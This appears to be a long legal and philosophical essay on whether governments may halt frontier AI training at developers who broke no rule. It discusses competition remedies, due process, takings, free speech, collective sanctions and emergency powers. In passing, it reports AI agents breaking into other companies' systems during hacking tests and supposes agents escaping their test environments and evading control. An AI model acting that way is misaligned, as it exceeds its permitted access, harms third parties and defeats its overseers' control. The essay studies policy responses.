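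British competition law goes further than most in allowing remedies without a finding of fault. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market if it suspects that some feature of the market is harming competition. If an independent group of its panel members confirms this, the CMA must do what is reasonable and practicable to fix the problem. It can order companies to change their practices, or even to sell parts of their business, without finding that any of them broke the law, but it can't fine them for the original problem.

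The CMA opened an investigation into retail banking in November 2014 and concluded in August 2016 that older, larger banks did not have to compete hard enough for customers. Few people switched banks, partly because the costs of different accounts were hard to compare. In February 2017, the CMA ordered nine banks to let other companies read a customer's account information and make payments through a common technical interface, if the customer agreed. The banks also had to pay for a body to develop the standards.

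The main deadline was January 2018, but several banks missed it, and the last of them took years longer to comply fully with the order. More than ten million people and small businesses in Britain now use open banking. This shows that the remedy works technically, but it is weaker evidence that banks compete harder. EU payments law also required some similar access, regardless of the order.

The CMA chose the nine banks for their size, and smaller banks had no duties under the order. An order that names its targets is easy to enforce, but a bank that grew large after 2017 would not automatically be added. Sending identical orders to seven AI developers would have the same weakness, because an eighth would not be bound.

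Germany adopted a similar power in 2023, in section 32f of its competition act. The Federal Cartel Office must first complete an inquiry into a sector, then find a significant and continuing disruption of competition that its ordinary powers seem unlikely to fix. It can then order companies to grant access to data or interfaces, for example, or to separate parts of their business. As a last resort, it can break up a dominant company. It can act only against companies that contributed substantially to the disruption, but they need not have broken the law. The office opened its first proceeding under the section in 2025, into wholesale fuel.

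Both laws offer a possible answer to the worry that AI developers are caught in a race that none of them can leave. Under a similar law, an investigator could find that competition was making a market unsafe, then impose a common remedy without deciding who started the race. But the British and German laws exist to increase competition, and a regulator couldn't use them to slow every developer down. Congress or Parliament would have to write a new test based on safety. Such investigations also take one or two years, so they would be better suited to setting lasting rules on how developers work than to responding to an emergency.

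### What would carry over to AI

The NRC could issue its nuclear orders quickly partly because every operator held a licence whose terms the agency could change. American AI developers hold no such licence. Requiring them to register would give a regulator a list of companies to send orders to, but threatening to revoke a registration would put little pressure on a company that doesn't need it to do business. Fines for disobeying an order would have to be larger to make up for this.

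The NRC also keeps its own inspectors at nuclear plants. Enforcing a grounding in aviation hardly requires on-site inspectors, because a banned plane is easy to spot in the air. A training run inside a data centre is harder to spot, and no US law puts government inspectors inside AI developers. The outside evaluators that Amodei has offered to host would be the nearest substitute.

Nuclear and aviation regulators also use agreed measures of risk. The FAA, for example, expects an aircraft system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. AI has no such accepted figure, so a regulator can't yet set a threshold as precisely as bank supervisors set capital buffers. But regulators grounded the 737 MAX, which had passed its safety assessment, because two of its crashes were similar. A regulator could compare AI incidents in the same way. The lack of a settled measure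 is therefore a bigger problem for a standing limit on capabilities than for an emergency power.

Several details of these measures would transfer to AI fairly easily. An AI order could let a developer show that a requirement is unnecessary or harmful in its own case, as the NRC's did, and could allow work on repairs to continue, as the FAA's did. Short terms like ESMA's would suit a halt to training, because officials would have to review the evidence again and could fix bad drafting early. ESMA's three months may even be too long for an industry where developers release new models every few weeks. A ban on helping others evade the order, like ESMA's, would also be useful, but ESMA's couldn't stop customers from going to sellers abroad, and AI training could move abroad too.

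Deciding when to end an AI moratorium would be harder. Airlines could fly the 737 MAX again once they had made the repairs on the FAA's list, but there is no agreed list of repairs for a model that attacks outside systems because of how its developer trained it. A legislature could set an end date instead, as the SEC's law did, but the moratorium might then expire before anyone had solved the problem.

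None of these cases is a precedent for stopping a whole industry from developing its next product. Nuclear plants kept running, and traders could still sell shares they owned. The wartime closure of American gold mines comes closer. The nuclear orders are a good model for dealing with a shared, fixable fault, such as badly isolated hacking tests. The cases also support the idea of a short, renewable moratorium on frontier training, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it would reduce the danger.

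Such evidence might not appear afterwards either. Beber and Pagano could measure the effects of the short-selling bans only because some countries and some shares were exempt. If every frontier developer stopped on the same day, there would be no comparison group, and six months without incident could mean either that the pause had worked or that nothing would have happened anyway.

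## What does the law owe a firm that has broken no rule?

A developer can't defeat a halt in court just by proving that it obeyed every rule, but American and European law give blameless companies some protection. Depending on how the government imposes the halt, a developer may have a right to be heard or to receive compensation. It may also be able to argue that officials singled it out, went further than the danger required or restricted its speech. These arguments matter only if a statute authorises the halt, because otherwise a court could strike it down without considering them.

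### The right to be heard

Two US Supreme Court cases about taxes in Denver still largely determine who gets a hearing under the Constitution. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), a local board had decided how much each landowner should pay for paving a street. The owners could send in written objections, but the Court held that they also had a right to present arguments and evidence in person. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization of Colorado* (1915), the Court ruled against a property owner who sued after Colorado's tax boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in the city by 40 percent without hearing any of the owners.

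Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that when a rule applies to more than a few people, it is impracticable to give each of them a direct say. He acknowledged that general laws can harm people, "sometimes to the point of ruin", but said those people have some power over the politicians who make the laws. He distinguished the paving case because it involved relatively few people, "exceptionally affected, in each case upon individual grounds".

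An order binding five developers covers a small group, as in *Londoner*, but the reason for it may be general, as in *Bi-Metallic*. Later courts have tended to put more weight on the reason. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Supreme Court let a regulator set charges for the whole railway industry without oral hearings, because the regulator had not singled out any railway. If officials halted all training above 10²⁶ operations because they thought training on that scale was dangerous, courts would probably treat the halt as a rule. If they instead sent orders to five companies because of how each company's models had behaved, each company could dispute the facts about its own models and would have a much better claim to a hearing.

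Holmes's practical reason is weak when the group is so small, since officials could easily hear five companies in a week. His political reason is stronger, because the developers have few votes but enough money and access to make sure Congress knows their views.

A right to a hearing doesn't always mean a hearing before the government acts. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop work at a surface mine immediately if they found an imminent danger. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might wait about 40 days for a decision after its hearing. A court could find that too slow if the developer's main product was switched off in the meantime.

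Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon produced two rulings on this point in 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that a designation under one statute was unlawful. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, one reason was that Anthropic had no notice or chance to respond before the government publicly barred it from federal work. She also found that officials had misunderstood how the technology worked, and that the company could have "readily dispelled" the mistake.

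In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different statute. It rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly given Anthropic its reasons and let the company contest them, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reports that Anthropic's victory in California did not lift the second designation.

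Both rulings concern what the government buys, not whether a company may operate, so a halt to training would call for at least as much care. Officials took less care over the export control letter that Anthropic received in June. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials provided only verbal evidence. The mistake Lin described is also a practical reason to consult developers early, since they know things about their systems that officials don't.

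If Congress halted all frontier training, the developers would have no constitutional right to a hearing. An agency that did the same by rule would normally have to consider written comments, unless it had good cause to skip that step. If the agency instead issued separate orders based on each developer's conduct, it would probably owe each developer a hearing, though possibly not until after the order took effect.

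### Laws that name one company

The US Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish particular people without a trial. A law may still name someone if it doesn't punish them. After Richard Nixon resigned as president, Congress passed a law to take custody of his papers and tapes and nobody else's. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the Supreme Court upheld it and called him "a legitimate class of one". His predecessors' papers were already in libraries or on their way there, but Nixon had made an agreement that would have allowed the destruction of his tapes.

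In 2024 Congress named a company. It made it unlawful to distribute or maintain TikTok in the United States unless the app's Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The D.C. Circuit (2024), the appeals court in Washington, agreed that the law was specific but found that it was not a punishment under any of three tests:

- The historical test compares the law with older legislative punishments, such as confiscation or a ban on practising a profession. The judges thought this law was closer to an ordinary restriction on a line of business, because TikTok could return at any time after a sale.
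- The functional test considers whether the burden is so disproportionate that the stated purpose can't be the real one. Removing a security risk was a conventional, forward-looking purpose.
- The motivational test looks for an intention to punish, but it can decide the case only if there is "unmistakable evidence" of one.

The court left open whether the ban on attainder protects companies at all. It also rejected TikTok's claim that the law denied it equal protection by naming it, because the government had identified risks specific to that platform. It contrasted this with a 1988 case, when it struck down a media ownership law that in practice affected only one owner, Rupert Murdoch.

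A halt on all training above a threshold should pass these tests fairly easily. It would name no company, restrict a line of business and apply to newcomers. An end date, or a condition developers could meet, would make it look even less like a punishment. The risk is greater if legislators choose a threshold that only one company exceeds, especially after criticising that company in public. Angry speeches alone would probably not make the law an attainder, but officials who carry out a law have less protection. Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation against Anthropic partly because President Trump and Hegseth had publicly linked their actions to what the company had said.

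### Getting a general act before an EU court

In the European Union, whether a measure is general also affects who may challenge it. A company can ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to it, but to challenge a general act, it must normally show that the act is of direct and "individual concern" to it. An act is of individual concern to a company if some characteristic or situation sets the company apart from everyone else as clearly as if the act were addressed to it. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a German importer of clementines failed this test because anyone could start importing clementines.

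The test is hard to meet even in a tiny industry. The EU courts have repeatedly held that being able to list the affected companies is not enough if the act applies to them because of an objective situation. Five developers above a computing threshold could therefore fail the test, since a sixth could cross the threshold later.

Since 2009, companies have had an easier route to challenge general acts that are not legislation. A company must show only that the act concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami v Parliament and Council* (2013), a case that Inuit hunters and others brought against a ban on seal products, the Court of Justice confirmed that this route does not cover legislation.

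Developers might therefore be able to challenge common rules that the European Commission adopted under the AI Act. But if Parliament and the Council passed a law halting all frontier training, developers probably couldn't challenge it directly. They would have to contest a later measure enforcing it and argue that the law itself was invalid. If the first such measure was a fine, a developer would have to break the law to challenge it.

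### A general order aimed at one bank

On 9 October 2009, the British Treasury directed everyone in the UK's financial sector not to do business with Bank Mellat, a major Iranian bank, because of its alleged connection with Iran's nuclear programme. The direction bound the whole industry, but its purpose was to cut off the bank. Bank Mellat challenged the direction, and the UK Supreme Court set it aside in *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013).

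The judges held by six to three that the Treasury should have given the bank notice and a chance to respond before making the direction, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment*. The majority did not accept Parliament's approval of the direction, or the bank's ability to go to court afterwards, as a substitute for fair treatment at the start.

The vote on the choice of target was closer, at five to four. The Treasury was worried that companies involved in weapons programmes could use the bank. Lord Sumption, in a passage that Administrative Law Matters' *First Principles* quotes, replied that this was a problem with international banking in general, so other Iranian banks were just as likely to have such customers. The Treasury had thought financial sanctions and risk warnings were enough for those banks. Lord Sumption called the direction "irrational in its incidence". Bank Mellat then sued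 for damages, and the Treasury settled the claim in 2019.

American judges have been more tolerant of this kind of selection. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the company complained to the U.S. Supreme Court that other apps could collect just as much data. The justices answered that the government "need not address all aspects of a problem in one fell swoop". They also thought TikTok differed from other apps because of its size and its exposure to Chinese control, whereas the British majority saw no such difference between Bank Mellat and other Iranian banks. TikTok had also spent two years negotiating with officials before the government acted, while Bank Mellat had no warning.

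The closest equivalent in AI would be an order forbidding every data centre to sell computing power to one developer. The order would not be addressed to the developer, but under *Bank Mellat* a British minister would probably have to hear from the developer first and explain why its rivals could continue. A halt on all frontier training would largely avoid the complaint of being singled out, because it would treat comparable developers alike, but exemptions could bring the complaint back. If ministers let one company keep training because it did defence work, for instance, they would need evidence that the defence work justified treating it differently.

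### Does the government have to pay?

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. If officials seize property, they nearly always have to pay for it, but if they only restrict its use, they usually owe nothing. Two cases about wartime mines show the difference. In 1943 the government took control of coal mines to end a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it cover some of one company's losses. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered non-essential gold mines to close so that their workers could mine copper and other metals needed for the war, and the order lasted until the middle of 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had never taken possession of the mines.

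*Central Eureka* is probably the best American precedent for halting an industry that has broken no rule without paying its owners. The closure cost the mine owners nearly all their income. But the Court relied heavily on the demands of war, so a peacetime government could not rely on the case so confidently. Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented because he thought the closure affected the owners in much the same way as a temporary seizure.

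In a peacetime case, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), a planning agency had stopped nearly all building on some land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. The landowners argued that they had lost every use of their land during that time. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six to three. It held that a temporary ban is not automatically a taking, because the land recovers its value when the ban ends. It also worried that automatic compensation would push planners to rush. But it suggested that courts should be especially sceptical of a moratorium that lasts more than a year.

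Owners who can't show an automatic taking can still ask a court to weigh the economic damage, their reasonable expectations when they invested, and the character of the government's action. Owners rarely win under this test, which comes from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978).

A developer ordered to halt training would have trouble showing an automatic taking. The D.C. Circuit recognised only two kinds in the TikTok case, a physical invasion and a complete loss of economically beneficial use. TikTok's claim failed because it could still sell its code, brand and user base. An AI developer could similarly still use its chips to run existing models, or rent them out. The Supreme Court also said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of goods, unlike landowners, should expect that new regulation might make their property worthless.

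The argument based on economic damage is stronger, because chips, unlike land, wear out and become obsolete. If a chip is useful for five years, a halt as long as the one at Lake Tahoe would take up more than half of that time. A developer that had borrowed billions of dollars for a data centre built only for training would have a better claim than one that could easily switch to serving customers.

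The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects property. Judges distinguish between depriving someone of property, which normally requires compensation, and controlling its use, which requires only a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), holding that fish farmers had no automatic right to compensation for stock destroyed to control disease.

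A control on use can still be unfair if one person bears too much of the burden. In *R (Mott) v Environment Agency* (2018), British officials cut a salmon fisherman's permitted catch by about 95 percent to protect fish stocks. The UK Supreme Court held that he should have received compensation, partly because the limits affected him much more severely than others who fished the same stocks.

A temporary halt that applied equally to all frontier training would therefore probably not require compensation in the United States or Europe. The government would be more likely to owe compensation if the halt lasted longer or if one developer lost far more than the others, and much more likely if it took over the idle chips for its own work.

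### Proportionality and precaution

European courts usually test a restriction for proportionality. In *Bank Mellat*, British judges considered whether the aim was important enough, whether the measure was rationally connected to it, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the measure struck a fair balance between the public interest and the bank's rights. These questions are hard to answer if scientists do not yet know how large a risk is. Under the precautionary principle, EU institutions may act before the evidence is complete.

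*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002) is the main case on how much evidence authorities need. Farmers were adding small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. In December 1998 the EU banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives, in case they bred resistant bacteria that could pass to people. Pfizer was the world's only producer of one of them, virginiamycin. It could challenge the ban because the EU had cut short an approval procedure that Pfizer had started, which made the ban of individual concern to it.

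The EU's scientific committee had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, whose national ban had started the dispute. The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, still upheld the EU ban. It held that EU institutions did not have to wait until people were harmed or scientists had proved the danger. They could also depart from the committee's conclusions, provided they explained why and relied on scientific evidence of comparable quality.

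But the court also held that the EU could not act on a purely hypothetical risk or demand zero risk. It had to base the ban on a scientific assessment that was as thorough as possible in the time available. The court thought the ban was proportionate partly because farmers could raise animals without the additives, and because the EU had allowed six months to phase them out and planned to review the decision.

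The United States has no general precautionary principle, and some statutes require an agency to show more than such a principle would before it acts. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Supreme Court set aside a strict limit on workplace exposure to benzene because the safety agency had not found that the existing level posed a significant risk. Congress can set a lower standard in a new law, as the drafters of the FRONTIER Act arguably did with their broad definition of an imminent risk.

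Under *Pfizer*, a European halt on all frontier training would need evidence about training itself. The break-ins of 2026 are good evidence that developers must isolate hacking tests, but a court could ask why a rule on isolation would not be enough. The case for a halt would be stronger if there were evidence that models became more likely to evade control as developers trained them with more computing power. Officials would not have to prove that a catastrophe would follow. They would be wise to publish their assessment of the risk, answer any expert body that disagreed, and set a date for review.

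### Would a ban on training restrict speech?

American developers could also rely on the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Models produce text and images, and developers use training to decide what kinds of answers the models give, much as an editor decides what to publish. Users also have a right to receive information. Code can be speech too, and a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects encryption source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas.

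The government would answer that it was regulating a machine's capabilities rather than speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. Model weights are even further from ordinary speech than source code, since they are long lists of numbers that nobody can read. Courts haven't settled whether a model's output is protected speech either. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI.

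In the TikTok case, the U.S. Supreme Court left a similar question open, assuming without deciding that the First Amendment applied. It then had to choose how strictly to review the law. A law that targets speech because of its content gets strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

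A limit on computing power appears content-neutral, because a developer could not escape it by changing its model's output. The best precedent for the developers might be *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only 11 publishers had to pay in 1974. The Supreme Court struck the tax down, partly because it fell on so few. A computing threshold also restricts something that speakers need and applies to only a few large companies. But Minnesota had no good reason to single out large newspapers except to raise money, whereas the models trained with the most computing power may be more dangerous.

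The government's choice of reasons could therefore decide the case. It would have a strong case if it cited cyberattacks or loss of control. If it said that new models would spread propaganda, a court might well conclude that it was objecting to their content. Congress had a similar problem with TikTok, because it worried both that China would collect Americans' data and that China would secretly influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law based only on the concern about data. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but doubted that the law was content-neutral, and he compared covert manipulation of content with ordinary editorial discretion.

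Under intermediate scrutiny, the government does not have to choose the least restrictive measure. The justices in the TikTok case deferred to Congress's prediction that China might use the data, even though there was no proof that it had. They also noted that the ban would not apply if ByteDance sold TikTok. But they stressed that their decision was narrow, and it depended heavily on a foreign adversary being involved. The government would have less reason to expect such deference in a case about Americans who train models in the United States. A record of failed milder measures would help the government, as its years of negotiation with TikTok did.

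Closer supervision has its own problems and may be no easier to defend than a halt. TikTok had offered the government a "kill switch" as part of a security agreement. The D.C. Circuit remarked that involving officials in the daily running of a communications platform would raise further First Amendment questions that a sale would not. An agency that could repeatedly decide which models to slow down or switch off might face the same objection, because it could favour models whose answers it liked.

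A ban on releasing finished models would be harder to defend than a ban on training, particularly if officials had to approve each release. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which require a speaker to get permission first, and publishing a model's weights looks more like publishing a work than training one does. A temporary halt on training above a computing threshold would have a better chance in court. The Supreme Court upheld a law that could have closed a platform with 170 million American users, and a halt on training would still let people use every model already on the market.

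## When is it legitimate to restrain blameless firms?

A halt on AI training may be unfair to the companies it stops even if a court upholds it. Whether a government would be right to impose one depends first on its purpose. It is unjust to punish a developer for a rival's conduct, even if doing so works, because the developer does not deserve it. But a danger can justify preventive restrictions on people who have done nothing wrong, as when health officials quarantine travellers who may be carrying a disease or police close the road below an unstable cliff. Defenders of a halt usually describe it as prevention, but a government that stops a whole industry just after one company's scandal may also intend it as punishment.

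### Making a group pay for one member

The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished four ways a group can be responsible for harm (*Collective Moral Responsibility*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The whole group may have to answer for a fault that only some members have. Every member may have the same fault, whether or not it contributed to the harm. Every member may have contributed to the harm. Or the fault may belong to the group as an organisation, independently of its members.

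The AI incidents of 2026 may be a case of shared fault. In Feinberg's example, many people drive home drunk and most arrive safely. Only the driver who hits someone is guilty of the injury, but the others may have been just as reckless and luckier. If several developers ran hacking tests without proper isolation and only some had agents that broke into other companies' systems, the rest were lucky in the same way. An order to isolate such tests would then correct a fault that all of the developers had.

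Making a whole group answer for one member's fault is much harder to justify. Feinberg associated this practice with groups whose members have strong ties and a common fate. In some clans that live in harsh conditions, for example, people accept that a family must answer for what one relative did. Frontier developers, by contrast, compete for customers and staff, and most would gain from a rival's disgrace as long as regulators blamed only the rival.

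The legal scholar Daryl Levinson defended group penalties on a different basis in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). In his view, an authority might punish blameless members of a group because they are well placed to identify, monitor and control the wrongdoer, and the threat of punishment gives them a reason to do so. Grameen Bank used a similar idea when it lent to small groups of villagers who guaranteed one another's loans. The villagers chose their own groups, and they knew better than the bank who was likely to repay.

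AI developers do not choose their competitors, can't see inside one another's data centres, and have no authority over one another. Acting together to discipline one of their number could also break antitrust law. Levinson's reasoning therefore gives little support to threatening to halt everyone's training after the next break-in, unless developers first get a way to check on each other.

*Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) tested collective penalties on groups of three. In each of 15 rounds, participants received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared project. A computer then checked the group's contributions with a probability of one in three. If anyone had put in ten tokens or fewer, the computer took seven tokens from that person or, in the collective version, from all three. Some groups could also punish their own members.

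The collective penalties did not improve cooperation overall. In groups that could punish their own members, people cooperated less under collective penalties than under individual ones. Most participants thought collective penalties were unfair, which Chapkovski considers a likely reason for the results. But the experiment didn't test Levinson's argument where it is strongest, because the computer could identify the culprit at no cost. Participants also couldn't track one another from round to round. The results are better evidence that people resent being penalized for someone else's fault, as a careful developer probably would, than that Levinson is wrong.

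*Of Sinners & Scapegoats* (Dillbary and Miceli, 2023) argues that most earlier writers on group liability concentrated on its benefits and neglected the harm to innocent members. In its economic model, an enforcer chooses how many people to punish and how severely. If punishment costs society nothing, as with a fine, and the enforcer ignores the harm to innocent people, the best way to deter crime is to spend nothing on finding the offender and to punish a random group or even the whole population. If punishment is expensive, as prison is, investigation becomes worthwhile. An official who thinks developers' losses are of no public concern has a similar reason to stop every developer without finding out which one has the dangerous flaw.

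### Is a preventive halt a collective sanction?

Dillbary and Miceli count sobriety checkpoints as collective punishment because police stop many innocent drivers to catch a few drunk ones. By that definition, a halt on all frontier training is also collective punishment. The broad definition is useful because it reminds officials to consider the burden on innocent people. But it puts a driver whom police delay for two minutes in the same category as one whom they fine for somebody else's drinking, even though they treat only the second as guilty.

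A narrower test is whether the government would have reason to impose the measure if no developer had misbehaved. If officials have evidence that training above a certain scale could produce a model that nobody can control, every developer's next training run above that scale is dangerous in itself, and a halt restrains each company because of what it is about to do. If the evidence shows only that one company is careless, halting the others amounts to punishing them for being in the same industry.

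A government could also use the same halt for both purposes. Suppose a regulator announces that all training will stop if any developer has another break-in. The halt itself might well prevent harm. But the announcement is meant to make developers control one another, so it is the kind of threat Levinson had in mind and has the same weaknesses.

Somebody has to bear the cost of a halt, even if it is purely preventive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* asks whether remedying harm should fall to those who caused it or to those best able to prevent it, and what part fairness should play. Developers are best able to prevent harm from their own models. They also chose a risky activity and would keep the profits if it went well, so it is reasonable for them to bear at least part of the cost.

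In *The Emergency Constitution*, Bruce Ackerman (2004) argued that the government should fully compensate, in money, innocent people it detains after a terrorist attack. A company ordered to leave its chips idle has a much weaker claim to compensation than a detainee does. Its rivals must stop too, so they can't overtake it in the meantime. But that protection is worth little to a developer that was about to take the lead, or to one that is paying interest on a data centre it can't use for anything else.

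### Rules that developers can plan around

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in *The Morality of Law* (1964), set out eight requirements for governing by law. Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should apply them as written. Friedrich Hayek similarly argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that people should be able to foresee how the government will use its coercive powers, so that they can plan their lives.

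A statute that stops all training above a published threshold from a future date would meet most of these requirements. It would bind the government's friends and critics alike, and no official would choose whom to stop. It would be weakest on stability, since developers commit money to data centres years in advance.

A general rule offers less protection when it applies to a tiny group. Hayek wanted legislators to make rules without knowing which people they would affect, which is impossible with five to ten developers. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he accepted that some rules have to single out a group, and suggested that such a rule is probably fair if most people inside the group and most people outside it support it. Several rival chief executives publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay, and by this test their agreement counts in favour of a common limit on the pace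 of AI development. But Amodei did not ask for a halt, so their agreement does not count as support for one.

A discretionary reserve power is less predictable than a statutory halt. Developers know the power exists, but they can foresee its use only if the trigger is clear. They can predict much less from a phrase such as "imminent catastrophic risk" than from a rule that applies when two companies' models have broken into outside systems in the same way within 90 days. However, a more precise trigger is more likely to miss a danger that nobody foresaw, and developers can more easily stay just outside it.

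A government without a reserve power is not necessarily more predictable. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, its use of export law departed from its earlier advice on cloud software. Officials who believe they face an emergency will probably look for some power to use, and developers can plan better around one written for the purpose. Hayek himself accepted that governments sometimes need emergency powers, but in the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979) he insisted that whoever declares the emergency should not gain power from it.

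### Who can contest the decision?

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices whenever he likes, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. But interference doesn't dominate people who control it. Pettit's example is someone who gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and asks him to return it only at a day's notice. Developers that want a law to slow every developer down are asking for something similar, though they can't consent on behalf of those that don't want it.

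In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that people must be able to contest what officials do, which requires knowing the reasons for a decision, having a way to object, and getting an impartial hearing. A reserve power may fail this test most badly when officials never formally use it. For instance, when OpenAI limited the release of a model at the White House's request, it had no order to contest. On Pettit's account, such pressure can be domination even if the request was sensible. A published order with reasons and a prompt hearing might dominate a company less, even if it imposed tighter restrictions.

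Pettit later added the "tough luck" test in *On the People's Terms* (2012). When a decision goes against people, they should be able to see it as bad luck rather than the work of a hostile will. A developer could more easily see a halt as bad luck if its competitors had to stop too.

Companies aren't citizens. In *Group Agency* (2011), Pettit and Christian List argue that the rights of organisations should depend on what is good for individual people. An official's power over a developer therefore matters mainly for its effect on the people who work for the developer, invest in it or rely on its models.

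The same theory counts at least as strongly against developers' power over the public. If a training run might lead to a catastrophe, the developer is exposing people to that risk without asking them, and they can't avoid it by refusing to buy the product. A careful developer resembles the kind master. Anthropic's pledge to halt training may have protected people while it lasted, but the company dropped it without needing their agreement. So there is a republican case for public control of frontier development even if every current developer is responsible.

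However, it isn't necessarily a case for a halt, because inspections or licences would also give the public some control, with less interference. No national law can give a say to people in other countries, who would face the same risk. And if officials could start and prolong a halt without answering to anyone, it would merely replace one uncontrolled power with another.

### What theories of emergency power would permit

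Suppose agents from three developers escape from their test environments in the same week. Officials suspect a flaw in how all frontier models are trained, but no statute lets anyone halt training. Theorists of emergency power would give the president very different advice.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, held the most permissive view. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in 1922. He thought no law could define an emergency in advance, so whoever holds ultimate power must decide whether one exists and what to do about it. On this view, the president could halt all frontier AI development for as long as he liked. Schmitt was right that legislators can't foresee every danger, but they can still limit how long an order lasts or require somebody else's approval.

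Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend a milder form of executive power in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), arguing that judges should defer to the executive in an emergency because it acts faster and has better information. With that deference, a halt would have a good chance of surviving in court. Their point about speed applies to AI, but the one about information is weaker because developers usually know more about their models than officials do, as the Pentagon's mistake about Anthropic's technology illustrates.

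Oren Gross's "extra-legal measures" model would let the president break the law if he thought it necessary, provided he openly admitted doing so. The public could then approve his action, perhaps through Congress, or hold him responsible. The aim is to avoid setting a bad precedent by stretching the law to cover an emergency. Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawbreaking as a virtue may stir up more panic to keep their power. The model would also be hard to apply to AI, because a developer could refuse to obey an order that the president himself admitted was illegal, and a court would have little reason to enforce it.

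Other theorists would want the legal authority to exist before it is needed. Clinton Rossiter's *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948) drew on the Roman Republic, whose system Ackerman also describes. The Senate could propose a dictator, but one or both consuls appointed him, and a consul could not appoint himself. The dictator served at most six months, without renewal, and depended on the Senate for money. Rome had about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none broke the time limit.

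Rossiter concluded that people who hold emergency powers should not decide when those powers begin or end. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce decide both, but only for one developer at a time and with court review of final orders. The Sanders-Casar pause would meet half of Rossiter's condition, because Congress would start it but the new agency could prolong it.

John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino observed in 2004 that established democracies now rarely use emergency powers of the Roman kind. Their legislatures prefer to pass ordinary statutes that give the executive temporary special powers, while the courts and the legislature continue to supervise the executive. A reserve power over AI developers would fit this legislative model. In the imagined emergency, the president would have to ask Congress for a statute. The main risk is that a temporary statute becomes a normal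 part of the law.

Ackerman wanted legislators to keep voting on whether to extend an emergency, by increasingly large majorities. The executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months, but further two-month extensions would need 60 percent, then 70, then 80. Leaving aside the filibuster, a halt backed by 56 Democratic senators would need no Republican votes for the first extension, but 4 for the second, 14 for the third and 24 for the fourth.

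He designed this scheme for terrorism, which he didn't think threatened the survival of established democracies. He worried that politicians would respond to panic with permanent restrictions on freedom. Requiring rising majorities works well against panic, which tends to fade. But the danger from AI could grow as models improve, and 21 senators might then be able to end a halt just as the evidence for it became stronger. The scheme would work better if the halt were only a way to gain time for permanent rules, which could pass in the ordinary way.

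Nomi Claire Lazar's *States of Emergency in Liberal Democracies* (2009) argues that the same values apply in emergencies as in ordinary times, although urgency can affect how much weight each one gets. Tribe and Gudridge's *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004) similarly criticizes talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. On Lazar's view, a halt could be justified, but the government would still owe developers reasons, equal treatment and an end to the halt as soon as that was safe.

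This is probably the most useful approach to AI. Stopping one industry's training runs is far less drastic than suspending a constitution, and legislators can judge it by the standards they already apply to quarantines and aircraft groundings.

### Capture, retaliation and emergencies that never end

A halt would lose much of its legitimacy if the leading developers controlled how officials used it. Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that concentrated industries lobby regulators, hire their former staff and influence the wording of rules. He proposes adapting the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis to AI. To reduce regulatory capture, he would make officials wait before joining a developer, require private meetings to be disclosed, involve outsiders in rulemaking, and give the regulator its own technical experts.

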